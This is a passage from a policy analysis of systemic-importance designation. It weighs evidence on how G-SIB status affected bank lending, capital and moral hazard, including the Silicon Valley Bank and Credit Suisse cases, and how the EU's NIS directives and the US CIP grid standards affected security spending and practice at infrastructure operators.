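*The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Violon, Durant and Toader, 2020) examines the whole balance sheets of 97 large banks in 22 countries from 2005 to 2016. The average G-SIB's assets grew by 10.3% a year before 2012 and by 0.5% a year afterwards. Growth at the other banks fell from 12.6% to 8.5%. The slowdown was 5.7 percentage points larger at G-SIBs, or 5.8 after controlling for differences between countries and banks.

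Window dressing could not produce a gap of 5.8 points a year. Over five years, that gap leaves a bank about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, and banks do not hide that much of their assets every December. The sample may have exaggerated the gap, however, because it included only banks with more than €200 billion of assets at the end of 2016. This favours undesignated banks that had grown and leaves out those that had shrunk below that size.

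The leverage ratio, measured against total assets, rose by an estimated 0.59 percentage points more at G-SIBs than at the other banks. This estimate is less secure. More than half of it comes from adjustments for size, profitability and type of business. Before those adjustments, the average ratio rose from 4.3% to 5.3% at G-SIBs and from 4.9% to 5.7% elsewhere, a difference of only about a quarter of a point. To produce a 0.59-point rise artificially, a G-SIB would need to shrink its assets by about 11% on the reporting date, which seems too much. A quarter-point rise would require shrinking them by about 5%, which is more plausible.

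Violon and colleagues found that designation had no effect on the risk-weighted capital ratio, to which the surcharge applies, because other banks were raising theirs too. A bank's leverage ratio equals its risk-weighted ratio multiplied by the average risk weight on its assets. If the leverage ratio of G-SIBs rose relative to other banks and their risk-weighted ratio did not, their average risk weight must also have risen relative to other banks. G-SIBs ended up with more equity per euro of assets, but there is no evidence in the study that their assets became safer than those of their peers. They did not necessarily take more risk, since new rules also raised the weights on some trading activities, which are mostly the business of large banks.

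More equity makes a bank safer even if it holds the same assets. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticised the FSB for assessing equity mainly by whether it prevents bankruptcy and discourages risk-taking. He argued that equity also reduces the need to sell assets after a loss. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and €4 billion of equity, and then loses €1 billion. To get back to a 4% ratio without raising new equity, it must cut its assets from €99 billion to €75 billion. After the same loss, a bank that started with €8 billion of equity must cut its assets only to €87.5 billion to get back to 8%. It sells less than half as much, so it pushes down prices less for everybody else. Studies that measure only whether lending becomes safer don't capture this benefit.

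Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021), in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, asked whether G-SIBs had become less important to the financial system. They calculated a version of the G-SIB score that removes the effects of exchange rates and of other banks' growth. They also searched banks' annual reports for signs of when banks began to act on the rules, and settled on 2015. In its report for that year, JPMorgan Chase described "dramatic actions" to reduce its surcharge.

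Only the less profitable G-SIBs lowered their systemic importance scores relative to similar banks outside the list. The scores of the more profitable ones changed in line with those of their peers, perhaps because profits make it easier for a bank to build the extra equity required of G-SIBs. Contribution to systemic risk, measured by combining the score with a market-based estimate of each bank's chance of default, fell significantly at the less profitable G-SIBs. It rose slightly at the more profitable ones, but the increase was not statistically significant.

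Window dressing could distort this finding more than any other on designated banks. The score depends on year-end figures, and the cuts were largest at banks close to a bucket threshold, where Naylor and colleagues found the most window dressing. Some of the apparent fall in importance could therefore have lasted only a few days. The difference between more and less profitable banks may still be real, but researchers could test it better once banks report averages over the year.

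### Supervision or the surcharge

Violon and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the combined effect of everything that follows from designation, so it cannot separate the surcharge from closer supervision. Degryse and colleagues attribute the cut in risky lending to supervision, partly because the first list did not include surcharges. The 28 banks also already had more capital than the new rules would require.

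Banks that could expect a surcharge below 2% cut lending to a given firm by 6.5%, while the six that could expect 2% or more made no statistically significant cut. If the surcharges had caused the cuts, those six should have cut the most.

The same result also weakens the supervision explanation, because the six banks faced closer supervision too and showed no measurable response. They may already have been closely supervised, or six banks may be too few to reveal an effect. The division also relies on a list of surcharges that the FSB published the day after the study period ended, so the researchers had to assume that banks had correctly guessed their places on it. They call their evidence about the cause suggestive.

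Better evidence for supervision comes from studies in which only the supervision changed. Degryse and colleagues review several of these:

- Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used the fact that the largest banks in each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts receive more attention from supervisors. Two banks of the same size can therefore receive different amounts, depending on their neighbours. The banks that received more had less risky loan portfolios.
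- Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2019) studied German banks that moved from national supervision to the European Central Bank's. These banks cut lending to the same firm by more than other banks did, mostly where the firm was risky.
- Bonfim and colleagues (2020) found that Portuguese banks lent less to "zombie" firms, which are barely able to pay their debts, after inspectors had examined their loans on site.

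The surcharge also has its own effects. *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2019) compares the eight US G-SIBs with 24 other large US banks between 2014 and 2017, using the Federal Reserve's confidential records of corporate loans of $1 million or more. All 32 banks faced similar stress tests and liquidity rules, but the G-SIBs' surcharge took effect in four equal yearly steps from 2016, so the researchers could check whether lending fell as it rose.

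A surcharge 1 percentage point higher reduced a bank's loan commitments to a firm by about 4% compared with the firm's other lenders. The bank was also about 3 percentage points more likely to end the relationship. If the effect is proportional, a bank with a 3.5% surcharge, the highest in the US at the time, would commit about 14% less.

The banks could not have adjusted their figures to avoid the first surcharges, because these depended on balance sheets from December 2014 and the Federal Reserve published the formula in August 2015. The main statistical weakness is that only eight banks paid a surcharge. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if each pairing of a bank and a firm were independent evidence, although a decision at one bank's head office could affect thousands of pairings. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than reported.

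Favara and colleagues also found that banks with higher surcharges obtained more collateral and guarantees, which protect a lender if the borrower fails. Those banks classed fewer borrowers as risky too, but this second finding is hard to interpret because G-SIBs use their own ratings to calculate their risk-weighted assets. A bank can lower its capital requirement by dropping risky customers or by rating the same customers more generously, and Favara and colleagues could not fully separate the two.

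Other capital rules have not reliably made banks choose safer assets. According to Favara and colleagues, Gropp and colleagues (2018) found that when European banks were ordered in 2011 to raise their capital ratios, they did so by shrinking, without changing their equity or the riskiness of their assets. The surcharge therefore seems mainly to reduce how much designated banks lend, and supervision seems to have more influence on whom they lend to.

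### Risk removed and risk moved

When a G-SIB stops lending to a risky firm, the firm may borrow less or borrow elsewhere. If it borrows less, there is less risk in the financial system, but the firm may have to give up worthwhile investments. If it borrows elsewhere, the risk moves to another lender, and the public gains only if that lender can bear the risk better or would do less damage by failing.

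Favara and colleagues found that US firms that relied on banks with high surcharges mostly replaced the lost credit by borrowing from other banks. The firms' total borrowing and investment did not fall. The study covers four years of good economic conditions, and the researchers warn that firms may find it harder to switch lenders in a recession. They also say that surcharges could undermine stability if lending moves to institutions with weaker requirements.

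Switching also makes the effect on G-SIBs look larger than it is. Suppose a firm borrows $100 million from each of two banks. The G-SIB cuts its loan to $98 million and the other bank raises its loan to $102 million. The gap between the two loans is now 4%, but the G-SIB has cut its lending by only 2% and the firm owes as much as before.

Degryse and colleagues found a different result for 2011 and 2012, when risky firms that depended on G-SIBs lost 13.1% of their total syndicated borrowing relative to other risky firms. Their investment growth was 5.4% lower, and their assets grew more slowly. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers describe this as the downside of a policy that achieved its aim. Some firms may have replaced the loans with bonds or ordinary loans from one bank, which the data do not cover, but the slower growth suggests that many did not. Credit was scarcer than in the years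 Favara and colleagues studied, so fewer lenders were willing to replace the G-SIBs.

Some of the risk may leave the banking system. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, linked the growth of lightly regulated non-bank lenders in the US corporate loan market to bank capital rules. They found that banks with less capital kept smaller shares of the loans they arranged. They studied capital rules in general, so their results do not show how much lending left G-SIBs because of designation.

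The FSB (2021) evaluated the reforms for systemically important banks and concluded that they had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without material side effects. Investment Executive's *Big banks bolstered by reforms* quotes the FSB's finding that other market participants had moved into the areas where large banks had cut back. The FSB treated this as reassuring because borrowers could still get credit, but it also means that some of the risk moved. The FSB was judging a policy it had helped to design, and most of its analysis covers the years before the pandemic.

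### What happened when Congress relaxed the rules

The studies of G-SIBs all have to separate the effects of designation from those of the aftermath of a financial crisis. A 2018 US law allows a test at a calmer time, because it relaxed the rules for banks below $250 billion. If the rules had been reducing risk, risk should have risen at those banks.

*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compares US banks that had $50 billion to $250 billion in assets with those that had $10 billion to $50 billion, from the start of 2015 to early 2020. After the law passed, risk-weighted assets rose at the larger banks relative to the smaller ones because the larger banks moved into riskier assets. Their contribution to systemic risk also rose. The lighter rules benefited their owners, as the banks became more profitable, spent less on compliance and gained stock market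 value.

This finding is harder to attribute to misreporting, since a bank that overstated its risk-weighted assets would raise its own capital requirement. But a bank that had been understating its risks might have made less effort to do so once it faced fewer rules, and its reported risk would then have risen even if its actual risk had not.

The comparison has other limits. The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion, so some banks in the larger group did not know at first how much relief they would get. The law also changed some rules for smaller banks, so they are an imperfect comparison group. The study has only about two years of data after the law, too little to show whether the extra risk led to more failures. Still, the result is hard to attribute to the financial crisis, and it fits the evidence that banks lent more cautiously after designation.

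Congress's decision in 2018 to ease the rules for some large banks also affects how to judge the loans that moved away from G-SIBs. Many of the other large US banks that Favara and colleagues studied were in that group, so the lending had moved to banks that soon had lighter rules.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, was one of the banks with lighter rules. It took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

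The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, published its own review on 28 April. It found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When supervisors found weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. KQED reported that the Federal Reserve also blamed the lighter rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision. According to a passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), heavier requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

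The review has weaknesses as evidence. Michael Barr, who led it, succeeded Randal Quarles as the Fed's top bank regulator in 2022, and the review criticises the 2019 changes that Quarles oversaw. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about the supervisors' changed attitude the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. It is easier to check whether a liquidity rule applied to a bank than whether its examiners felt discouraged from being strict.

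American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts the criticism of the managers and supervisors but rejects the emphasis on the 2018 law. It names inflation and the Fed's rate rises as the third main cause. The rate rises did cause Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but they affected every bank and most survived. The lighter rules also applied to many banks that did not fail. Silicon Valley Bank differed from most of these banks in how much it had invested in long-term bonds and how quickly its depositors could withdraw their money.

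Studies that measure risk by risk-weighted assets, or by how likely borrowers are to go bankrupt, would also have rated much of Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet as very safe. The bank held many bonds backed by the US government, which have low or zero risk weights because the government is very unlikely to default. So designated banks may have moved to safer borrowers without becoming less vulnerable to interest rates or to a run. Stress tests would have caught the problem only if they had assumed a sharp rise in rates.

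A single failure is weak evidence of whether lighter rules make failures more common. Suppose there are 20 banks of this kind, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year under heavy rules and a 1% chance under light ones. Over four years, the chance of at least one failure is 33% under the heavy rules and 55% under the light ones. So even though the light rules double the risk at every bank, they make at least one failure less than twice as likely.

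Individual cases can still show that a size threshold misses some dangerous banks and that heavier rules are not sufficient protection. The 2018 law stopped treating banks with less than $250 billion in assets as automatically important to the whole financial system. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, but authorities considered its failure a systemic danger, and the US government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared that the panic would spread. Credit Suisse was on the G-SIB list and had to meet a surcharge, but it needed a state-backed takeover nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed.

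## Whether designation signals a government rescue

Critics of designation had warned that it would lead lenders to expect government rescues like the Swiss one of Credit Suisse in March 2023. Their moral hazard argument has three steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

### What the argument assumes

Regulators designate a bank because its failure would harm the wider economy, so lenders may conclude that the government would never let it fail. This requires designation to change what lenders expect, and investors who already expected a government to save JPMorgan Chase learned nothing from seeing it on a list. Lenders also have to ignore the duties that come with designation. A designated bank must prepare for its own failure and issue debt that absorbs losses, which might suggest that its lenders would not be saved. If designation does signal a rescue, the cost of insuring a bank's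 debt against default should fall when regulators name it, especially if the naming is a surprise.

Lenders who expect a rescue should then charge the bank less and monitor its risks less closely. The weaker monitoring does more damage than the lower rate, because a bank that borrows at 3% whatever it does has more reason to gamble than one that pays 2.5% when it is careful and 4% when it is reckless. This part of the argument fails if riskier designated banks pay clearly more to borrow than safer ones.

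The bank must also use the opportunity to take more risk. Its managers have to want that risk, and its supervisors have to miss it or allow it. The evidence that designated banks moved away from risky borrowers counts against this step, although they might have moved further if their lenders had watched them more closely.

### How option prices reveal fear of a crash

*What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us* (Ngo and Puente-Moncayo, 2024) provides the main evidence that designation signals a rescue. It uses the prices of put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If a bank's share trades at $100, a put to sell at $80 is worth using only if the share falls below $80, so it insures against a crash, while a put to sell at $100 insures against any fall. The gap between the prices of the two puts measures how much investors fear a crash, beyond the share's ordinary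 ups and downs.

Traders compare options by converting each price into an "implied volatility", the size of share price swings that would justify that price under a standard formula. If the formula were exactly right, every option on a share would have the same implied volatility. But crash insurance has a higher one, and traders call the resulting curve the volatility smile.

The researchers measured how steep this curve was for each bank. They took six one-month puts with strike prices progressively further below the current share price, subtracted the implied volatility of a put at the current price from that of each, and added up the differences. If the put at the current price has an implied volatility of 30%, and the other six have 31%, 32%, 33%, 35%, 37% and 39%, the differences add up to 27 percentage points, so the bank's "tail risk" is 0.27.

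Ngo and Puente-Moncayo studied 85 US banks, 23 of which had at least $50 billion in assets, the level at which the Dodd-Frank Act treated a bank as important to the whole financial system. Average tail risk at the smaller banks was 64.4% higher in 2010–2017 than in 2001–2007, but it hardly changed at the large banks. Investors usually pay more for crash insurance for years after a crash, as they did after 1987, so the lack of change at the large banks needs explaining. They conclude that investors expected the government to step in before the large banks' shares could collapse.

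A rescue can change measured tail risk. In the month after the US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, AIG's tail risk fell by 93%, while MetLife's rose by 262% and Prudential's by 378%. The other two insurers' tail risk stayed above AIG's until the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated them as well.

The argument is about lenders, but the evidence comes from options on shares. A government can save a bank's lenders while leaving its shareholders with nothing, and investors who expected that kind of rescue would still pay a lot for insurance against a crash in the shares. The researchers did not use debt prices because bond prices barely react to risk until a bank is close to failure, and in 2010 only 17 of the 85 banks had credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default.

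### Whether the large banks were protected or just safer

Stricter rules could also explain the result. If stress tests and extra capital made large banks less likely to collapse, crash insurance on their shares should be cheaper even if nobody expects a rescue. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo ran several tests to separate the two explanations.

The most direct test used the rating agency S&P's downgrade of US government debt on 5 August 2011. A government with weaker credit can promise banks less support, but no bank rule changed that month. Tail risk tripled at the large banks and returned to its earlier level by December, while it stayed about the same at the smaller ones. The result holds after allowing for how much government debt each bank owned. However, the downgrade may not fully explain the increase, because stock markets fell sharply worldwide at the same time and Europe was in a debt crisis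 to which the largest US banks were probably more exposed than regional ones.

The researchers also found no drop in tail risk at the $10 billion and $250 billion thresholds, where rules get stricter but the label does not change. The $10 billion result is weak evidence because that threshold brought much lighter duties than the $50 billion one, so any safety effect should also have been smaller. The $250 billion result is stronger evidence because banks above that threshold face extra capital rules, but only eight banks in the sample were that large.

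Share prices also seem to support the rescue explanation, but only weakly. Large banks' shares rose 5.2% more than the market would predict when the Senate passed the Dodd-Frank bill, and 1.4% more when the House agreed to the final text. But across all seven dates that the researchers examined, large banks' average abnormal returns add up to a loss of about 1.3%, against 3.2% for smaller banks. Investors may have thought the Act was bad for large banks but worse for small ones, which is much weaker evidence than a gain from the label would be.

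Finally, the large banks took on some kinds of risk. The share of their liabilities made up of short-term wholesale funding was 3 percentage points higher than at smaller banks before the crisis and 10 points higher afterwards. Their lending to other financial firms also grew relative to smaller banks', though their share of bad loans did not. A change in the sample may explain part of this. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which rely heavily on wholesale funding, became bank holding companies only in September 2008, so the regulatory filings the study uses do not cover them before then.

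Even if investors did expect rescues, the designation may not have been the reason. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets received 82% of the $205 billion of capital that the government put into banks in 2008 and 2009, and investors could see this without the designation. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo attribute the change to the bailouts and the designation together, and they cannot separate the two with their data.

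A cleaner test would use banks that received the label before the duties. The first G-SIB list came close, since the FSB named the banks in 2011 and the surcharges began in 2016, but investors knew that heavier rules were coming. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo cite Bongini and colleagues (2015), who found that bank shares fell when the list came out, and Moenninghoff and colleagues (2015), who found that they rose. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo add that a fall is hard to interpret, because investors may have expected either less protection or higher compliance costs.

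### What designated banks pay to borrow

Researchers can also separate the explanations by comparing the actual cost of insuring a bank's debt with a model's estimate based on the bank's share price. The model estimates what the insurance should cost given the bank's chance of getting into trouble. If the bank simply becomes safer, both costs fall together, but if lenders expect a rescue, the actual cost falls below the estimate.

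The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) used this method on 33 designated banks in Europe and the United States. The gap peaked during the financial crisis and shrank substantially after 2012, but it remained wider than before the crisis. Two other methods also showed that designated banks' advantage fell after 2012, to about its pre-crisis level. Comparisons of bond yields gave inconsistent results across Canada, Germany and the EU as a whole. The FSB does not claim that its reforms caused the decline, and warns that investors underpriced risk before the crisis, which makes those years a poor benchmark.

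The FSB's model assumes that a rescue does not benefit shareholders, but Ngo and Puente-Moncayo's interpretation of option prices is correct only if it does. If shareholders do benefit, the FSB's method understates the subsidy. Otherwise, the option prices cannot reflect an expected rescue, and the large banks probably did become safer.

Studies of banks' own lending and borrowing do not show a growing subsidy either. Violon and colleagues found that G-SIBs paid about 0.4 percentage points less interest on deposits than other large banks between 2005 and 2016, and that designation had no detectable effect on that gap. They infer that the expectation of rescue survived the reforms. The result does not support the idea that designation strengthened this expectation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of a few tenths of a percentage point in either direction. Deposits are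 also a poor test, because insured depositors have little reason to care which bank holds their money.

Behn and Schramm found that the gap between G-SIBs' and other banks' interest rates on syndicated loans narrowed after the reforms. A bank that borrows cheaply can lend cheaply, so they read this as indirect evidence of a smaller subsidy. But the capital surcharge also makes lending more expensive for G-SIBs, which could narrow the gap even if creditors' expectations of a rescue had not changed.

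The most useful evidence compares debt that would bear losses if a bank failed with debt that would not. Many large banks consist of a holding company that owns operating banks, and in most plans for a bank's failure, the holding company's lenders take the losses while the operating banks stay open. The FSB found that since 2014 the cost of insuring holding companies' debt had risen relative to the cost of insuring their operating banks' debt. Debt that must absorb losses also pays more interest than similar debt that need not, and the difference is larger at riskier banks. Lenders therefore seem to consider risk when they think they might lose money. In calm markets, however, the extra interest at weaker banks almost disappears.

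The FSB's 2021 report found that the reforms had reduced moral hazard, but it relied partly on indirect evidence because few banks had gone through the new procedures for handling a failure. The FSB also counted at least eight cases since 2016 in which governments had put public money into troubled banks.

The early months of the pandemic also suggested that the expectation of rescue could return. An addendum to that report, the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021), estimated the subsidy from share returns, assuming that investors accept a lower return from a bank they think the state protects. Designated banks' advantage over large undesignated banks rose from 0.4% to 1.1% a year between March and August 2020, though it remained below its peak of several percent in early 2009. The banks' designation did not change during those months, so something else must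 have caused the rise, probably the scale of government support for the economy.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the first G-SIB to fail, and the authorities had planned a "bail-in" for it. They would have cancelled its shares and its Additional Tier 1 bonds, a kind of debt designed to absorb losses early, then turned other loss-absorbing bonds into new shares, so that those bondholders paid for rebuilding the bank. According to PwC's *FSB Bericht zum Ausfall von Banken im Jahr 2023*, a summary of the FSB's review, the authorities would have done this if they had not agreed a merger with UBS.

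The Swiss authorities chose the merger, which the state backed with guarantees against some of UBS's losses and on emergency loans. The regulator still wrote off the Additional Tier 1 bonds. The other bondholders kept their claims, which passed to UBS, and shareholders received some UBS shares. Both groups did better than they would have under the bail-in. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo's argument depends on shareholders, too, benefiting from a rescue.

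The FSB (2023) called the bail-in an "executable alternative" to the merger. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, was less confident. She said that winding up a global bank was legally possible but would cause considerable economic damage (BusinessLIVE, *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*, 2023). Lenders who heard this had reason to expect that a government would again avoid a bail-in.

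Credit Suisse's lenders did not behave as if they were safe. *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* (Wenger, 2025) reports that the bank was running out of money even after an emergency loan from the central bank. Depositors who trusted designation to bring a rescue would have had little reason to leave. Lenders may still have charged the bank too little interest for years before the run, so the run does not show that designation never mattered.

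The Credit Suisse case gives little support to the claim that designation caused the bank's risk-taking. A parliamentary inquiry blamed years of mismanagement and criticised the Swiss regulator for relaxing the bank's capital requirements, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024) reports that this 2017 decision hid the bank's true condition and delayed corrective action. The duties meant to offset any encouragement designation gave to risk-taking were therefore weaker than they looked.

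The same month, the US government protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not a G-SIB. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) acknowledges that banks not on the G-SIB list can still be systemic. Lenders who watched both cases could reasonably conclude that a bank's rescue depends more on how much the authorities fear its failure than on whether it is on the list.

### When a label could encourage risk

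Designation can cause moral hazard only if lenders believe the government can afford to rescue the firm. The FSB found that designated banks' funding advantage tends to be larger where government debt is low relative to the economy, and the US downgrade is consistent with this. According to Daily Sabah, Switzerland's one remaining major international bank has a balance sheet larger than the Swiss economy, which makes it harder for the government either to afford a rescue or to accept a failure.

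Designation can make lenders less watchful only if they would otherwise charge for risk. It cannot have this effect on insured depositors, who were not monitoring the bank's risk before. It matters more for large uninsured depositors and bondholders, who can demand a higher rate or take their money elsewhere. The same would be true outside banking, for example if investors came to expect a government to rescue an AI developer.

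Lastly, for designation to signal a rescue, lenders must doubt that any plan to impose losses on them will be used. Higher interest on loss-absorbing debt suggests that many lenders took such plans seriously before 2023. Finance Watch, a public-interest group, told the FSB that this debt protects the public only if a bail-in is feasible, whereas equity is available at all times. A government that wants to designate firms without promising to save them can therefore rely more safely on equity than on this debt, because equity absorbs losses without an emergency decision to impose them.

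## Whether critical infrastructure operators spend more on security

Most of the evidence on whether designation makes hospitals, water companies and power utilities safer comes from their own answers in surveys and interviews. Researchers can study banks through their loan records, balance sheets and share prices, but these operators publish nothing comparable about their computer security, partly because the details would help attackers. Their answers are most useful on how much they spend, less useful on what they do differently, and of little use on whether they suffer fewer or milder incidents.

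### What the EU's surveys found about spending

In 2020, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began surveying organisations under the first NIS directive. *NIS Investments* (Drougkas, Bafoutsou and Paggio, 2020) reported the answers of 251 of them in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. The organisations rated the directive's effect on their security from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), and 82% gave it a 4 or 5.

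The organisations had spent little to comply with the directive. The average budget for carrying it out was about €175,000, for a programme that usually lasted 14 to 18 months. Annual security budgets most commonly fell between €10 million and €25 million, so an average programme would have cost an organisation in that range 0.7% to 1.75% of one year's security budget. Just over half of the organisations took on no extra staff, and most of those that hired in-house staff hired four people or fewer.

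Nearly half of energy operators set aside over €250,000, compared with about a quarter of all respondents. Energy operators also rated the directive more highly, with 73% giving it the top mark, compared with 42% overall. The higher spending may have brought more benefit, but only 30 energy operators took part, and organisations that have spent heavily may be reluctant to say the money was wasted.

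Drougkas, Paggio and colleagues (2021), in *NIS Investments*, extended the survey to 947 organisations in all 27 member states, and 49% reported a significant or very significant effect. This figure is not directly comparable with the 82% from 2020, because the 2021 question asked about the size of the effect, whereas the 2020 scale ran from harmful to helpful. An organisation that found the directive mildly helpful could give it a 4 in 2020 without calling its effect significant in 2021. Two-thirds had needed a dedicated budget, with a median of €40,000, or about 5% of their security budgets.

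Later editions tracked security as a share of all spending on information technology (IT). The median share was between 6.7% and 7.7% in 2020 and 2021 and 7.1% in 2022. It then rose to 9% in 2023, according to ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*. The latest edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), found that it was still 9% in 2024 across 1,080 organisations.

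Median security spending doubled from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023, then reached €1.5 million in 2024. More of the money now goes to technology and outside contractors. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff in the latest edition, the lowest share so far, mainly because the rest of the IT workforce grew faster.

### Other reasons for spending to rise

Some of the increase may come from changes in who answered. The 2024 edition included the sectors that NIS2 was about to add, as well as manufacturing, and ENISA does not survey a fixed group of organisations. If five organisations spend €0.3 million, €0.5 million, €0.7 million, €1.4 million and €2 million on security, the median is €0.7 million. If two more that spend €4 million and €6 million join the survey the next year, the median doubles to €1.4 million even if no organisation has increased its spending.

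The answers are also the organisations' own estimates. Sampling error is a minor problem, since the 82% would be within about five percentage points of the true figure in a random sample of 251. Bias could be much larger, because a security manager whose budget grew thanks to the directive has a reason to praise it.

The surveys also lack a comparison group of similar organisations that the directive did not cover, so it is unclear how much spending would have risen anyway as attacks became more common. BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low* describes an industry survey in which security's share of IT spending rose for five years, to 11.9%, before falling to 10.9%. That survey was not about the directive, so its result suggests that companies were spending more on security for other reasons too. Its figures are not directly comparable with ENISA's.

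Other laws make it harder to isolate the directive's effect on spending. In the 2020 survey, 52% of organisations said that prioritising other regulations, such as the EU's data protection law, was an obstacle to carrying out the directive. A third cited stronger national rules, and in France 59% did. Some of these organisations' security work would have happened without the directive. In the latest edition, 70% named regulatory compliance as a main reason for their security spending, but the question grouped NIS2 with separate EU laws on financial firms and digital products.

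Taken together, the surveys make it likely that covered organisations spend more on security than they did in 2020. As for the cause, they support only the narrower claim that the first directive led many organisations to pay for a modest compliance programme.

### The 41% gap with the United States

Drougkas and colleagues also reported in 2020 that EU organisations spent a 41% smaller share of their IT budgets on security than American ones. If an American company spent 6% of its IT budget on security, a European one would spend about 3.5%. This gap does not by itself show that the directive had failed or that Europe needed a stronger one.

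The figure comes from market data collected by Gartner, a research firm, not from the survey of 251 organisations. Gartner's data include sectors outside the directive. They show that banks spent more than 5% of their IT budgets on security, while transport, education and retail organisations spent less than 2.5%. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a different mix of industries.

The 41% gap was also measured in a single year, so it cannot show what the directive changed. Europe could have been catching up from a gap of 50% or falling further behind from one of 35%. The United States is not an unregulated comparison either, since the CIP standards for the power grid have been mandatory there since 2008.

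### What organisations did with the money

In the 2020 survey, about 64% of organisations said the directive had led them to buy systems that collect records of security events, and about as many had paid for staff training. Only 28% had bought tools for managing software vulnerabilities, and 5% had bought multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, though some probably had these already. Governance, risk and compliance was the area organisations most often named among their three largest investments (65%), ahead of network security (49%).

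Some of this spending probably made a difference. Four-fifths of the organisations had a way to report incidents to their national authority. In the 2021 survey, almost half thought the directive had strengthened their ability to detect incidents, but only 26% thought it had improved their ability to recover from them.

Patching, or installing a supplier's fix for a known flaw, is a more informative measure because it is a specific task with a date. In the latest edition, 28% of organisations took more than three months on average to patch critical flaws in critical systems. The published report puts the share that took a month or longer at 63%, but the individual answers add up to about 60%. In the 2022 edition the figure was 56%. The samples differ, so this does not prove that patching got slower, but there is no sign that it got faster.

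Attackers often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, adds that advanced AI will cut the time it takes to find flaws from days to hours. An organisation that kept patching at the same speed would then be more exposed, even though it was no less careful.

Among small and medium-sized organisations, 51% took more than three months to patch, compared with 23% of large ones, and 63% had carried out no security test or assessment in the past year, compared with 24% of large ones. This fits the idea that firms close to a size threshold have the most trouble with new duties, although small firms would probably patch more slowly than large ones even without any rules.

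Official scores look better than these figures. Security Affairs' *ENISA NIS360 2026* reports that the agency's yearly assessment of whole sectors found steady improvement, and that the agency credited laws that organisations use to unlock investment. But ComplexDiscovery points out that the scores rest largely on what organisations and their supervisors report about themselves, not on independent tests. The scores also take account of the legislation in each sector, so a new law could raise a sector's score before any operator changed its behaviour.

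ENISA's separate index of national policy has a similar weakness. According to Zorz, member states scored almost 90 out of 100 for how essential and important organisations manage risks from their suppliers. Yet more than a third of the organisations ENISA surveyed outside banking felt mostly unprepared for an attack through a supplier. ENISA also changed the index's method in 2026, so the new scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

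### What people who work with the grid standards say

Interviews can show how a rule changes daily work, which a question about budgets cannot. Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people about the CIP standards between May and July 2024, for about an hour each. Nineteen had implemented the standards at utilities, eleven had helped draft them, ten had worked as consultants and eight as auditors. Many had held several of these roles, and they had 15 years of experience with the standards on average.

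All 22 participants said that the standards mattered and gave the industry a baseline of security. Seventeen considered financial penalties essential, and twelve thought the existing penalties were not enough of a deterrent. These views carry some weight because most participants had done the work that the standards require. Sahin and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations that credited the standards with reducing many risks and raising awareness at utilities.

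Most of the complaints were about how detailed the standards were. Nineteen participants described most of the standards as very prescriptive, and sixteen said detailed rules can become insecure if nobody updates them often enough. For example, the standards require passwords of at least eight characters, with several character types. One participant said this rules out passphrases, which are longer but simpler and which security specialists now prefer. A utility that follows the rule may therefore be less secure than one that follows current advice.

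Updating the standards is slow because many parties have to agree. Industry volunteers draft each standard, the industry votes on it, and NERC and the federal energy regulator then review it. One participant said it could take two to four years for a standard to take effect. A recent standard on monitoring traffic inside a utility's network took only about a year because the regulator ordered it, but one participant warned that few people yet understood how much utilities would have to do to comply.

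Utilities also have some influence over who is covered because they help draft the standards. They no longer choose their own critical assets, as they did under the first standards, but one participant had seen people from utilities with low-impact systems join drafting teams to keep those systems out of a new standard. Only four of the 22 participants raised conflicts of interest.

Sahin and colleagues asked mainly about challenges, so they probably heard more complaints than praise. The interviews are better evidence of how the standards cause problems than of whether those problems outweigh the benefits.

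### How compliance can displace security work

Because audits have dates and penalties and most security work does not, a utility with limited staff tends to do the work an auditor will check, even when its own engineers think something else is more urgent. All 22 participants said that preparing for audits took a lot of time, and 16 said that some utilities took staff off operations and maintenance to do it. Ten thought the effort was out of proportion to the security it brought.

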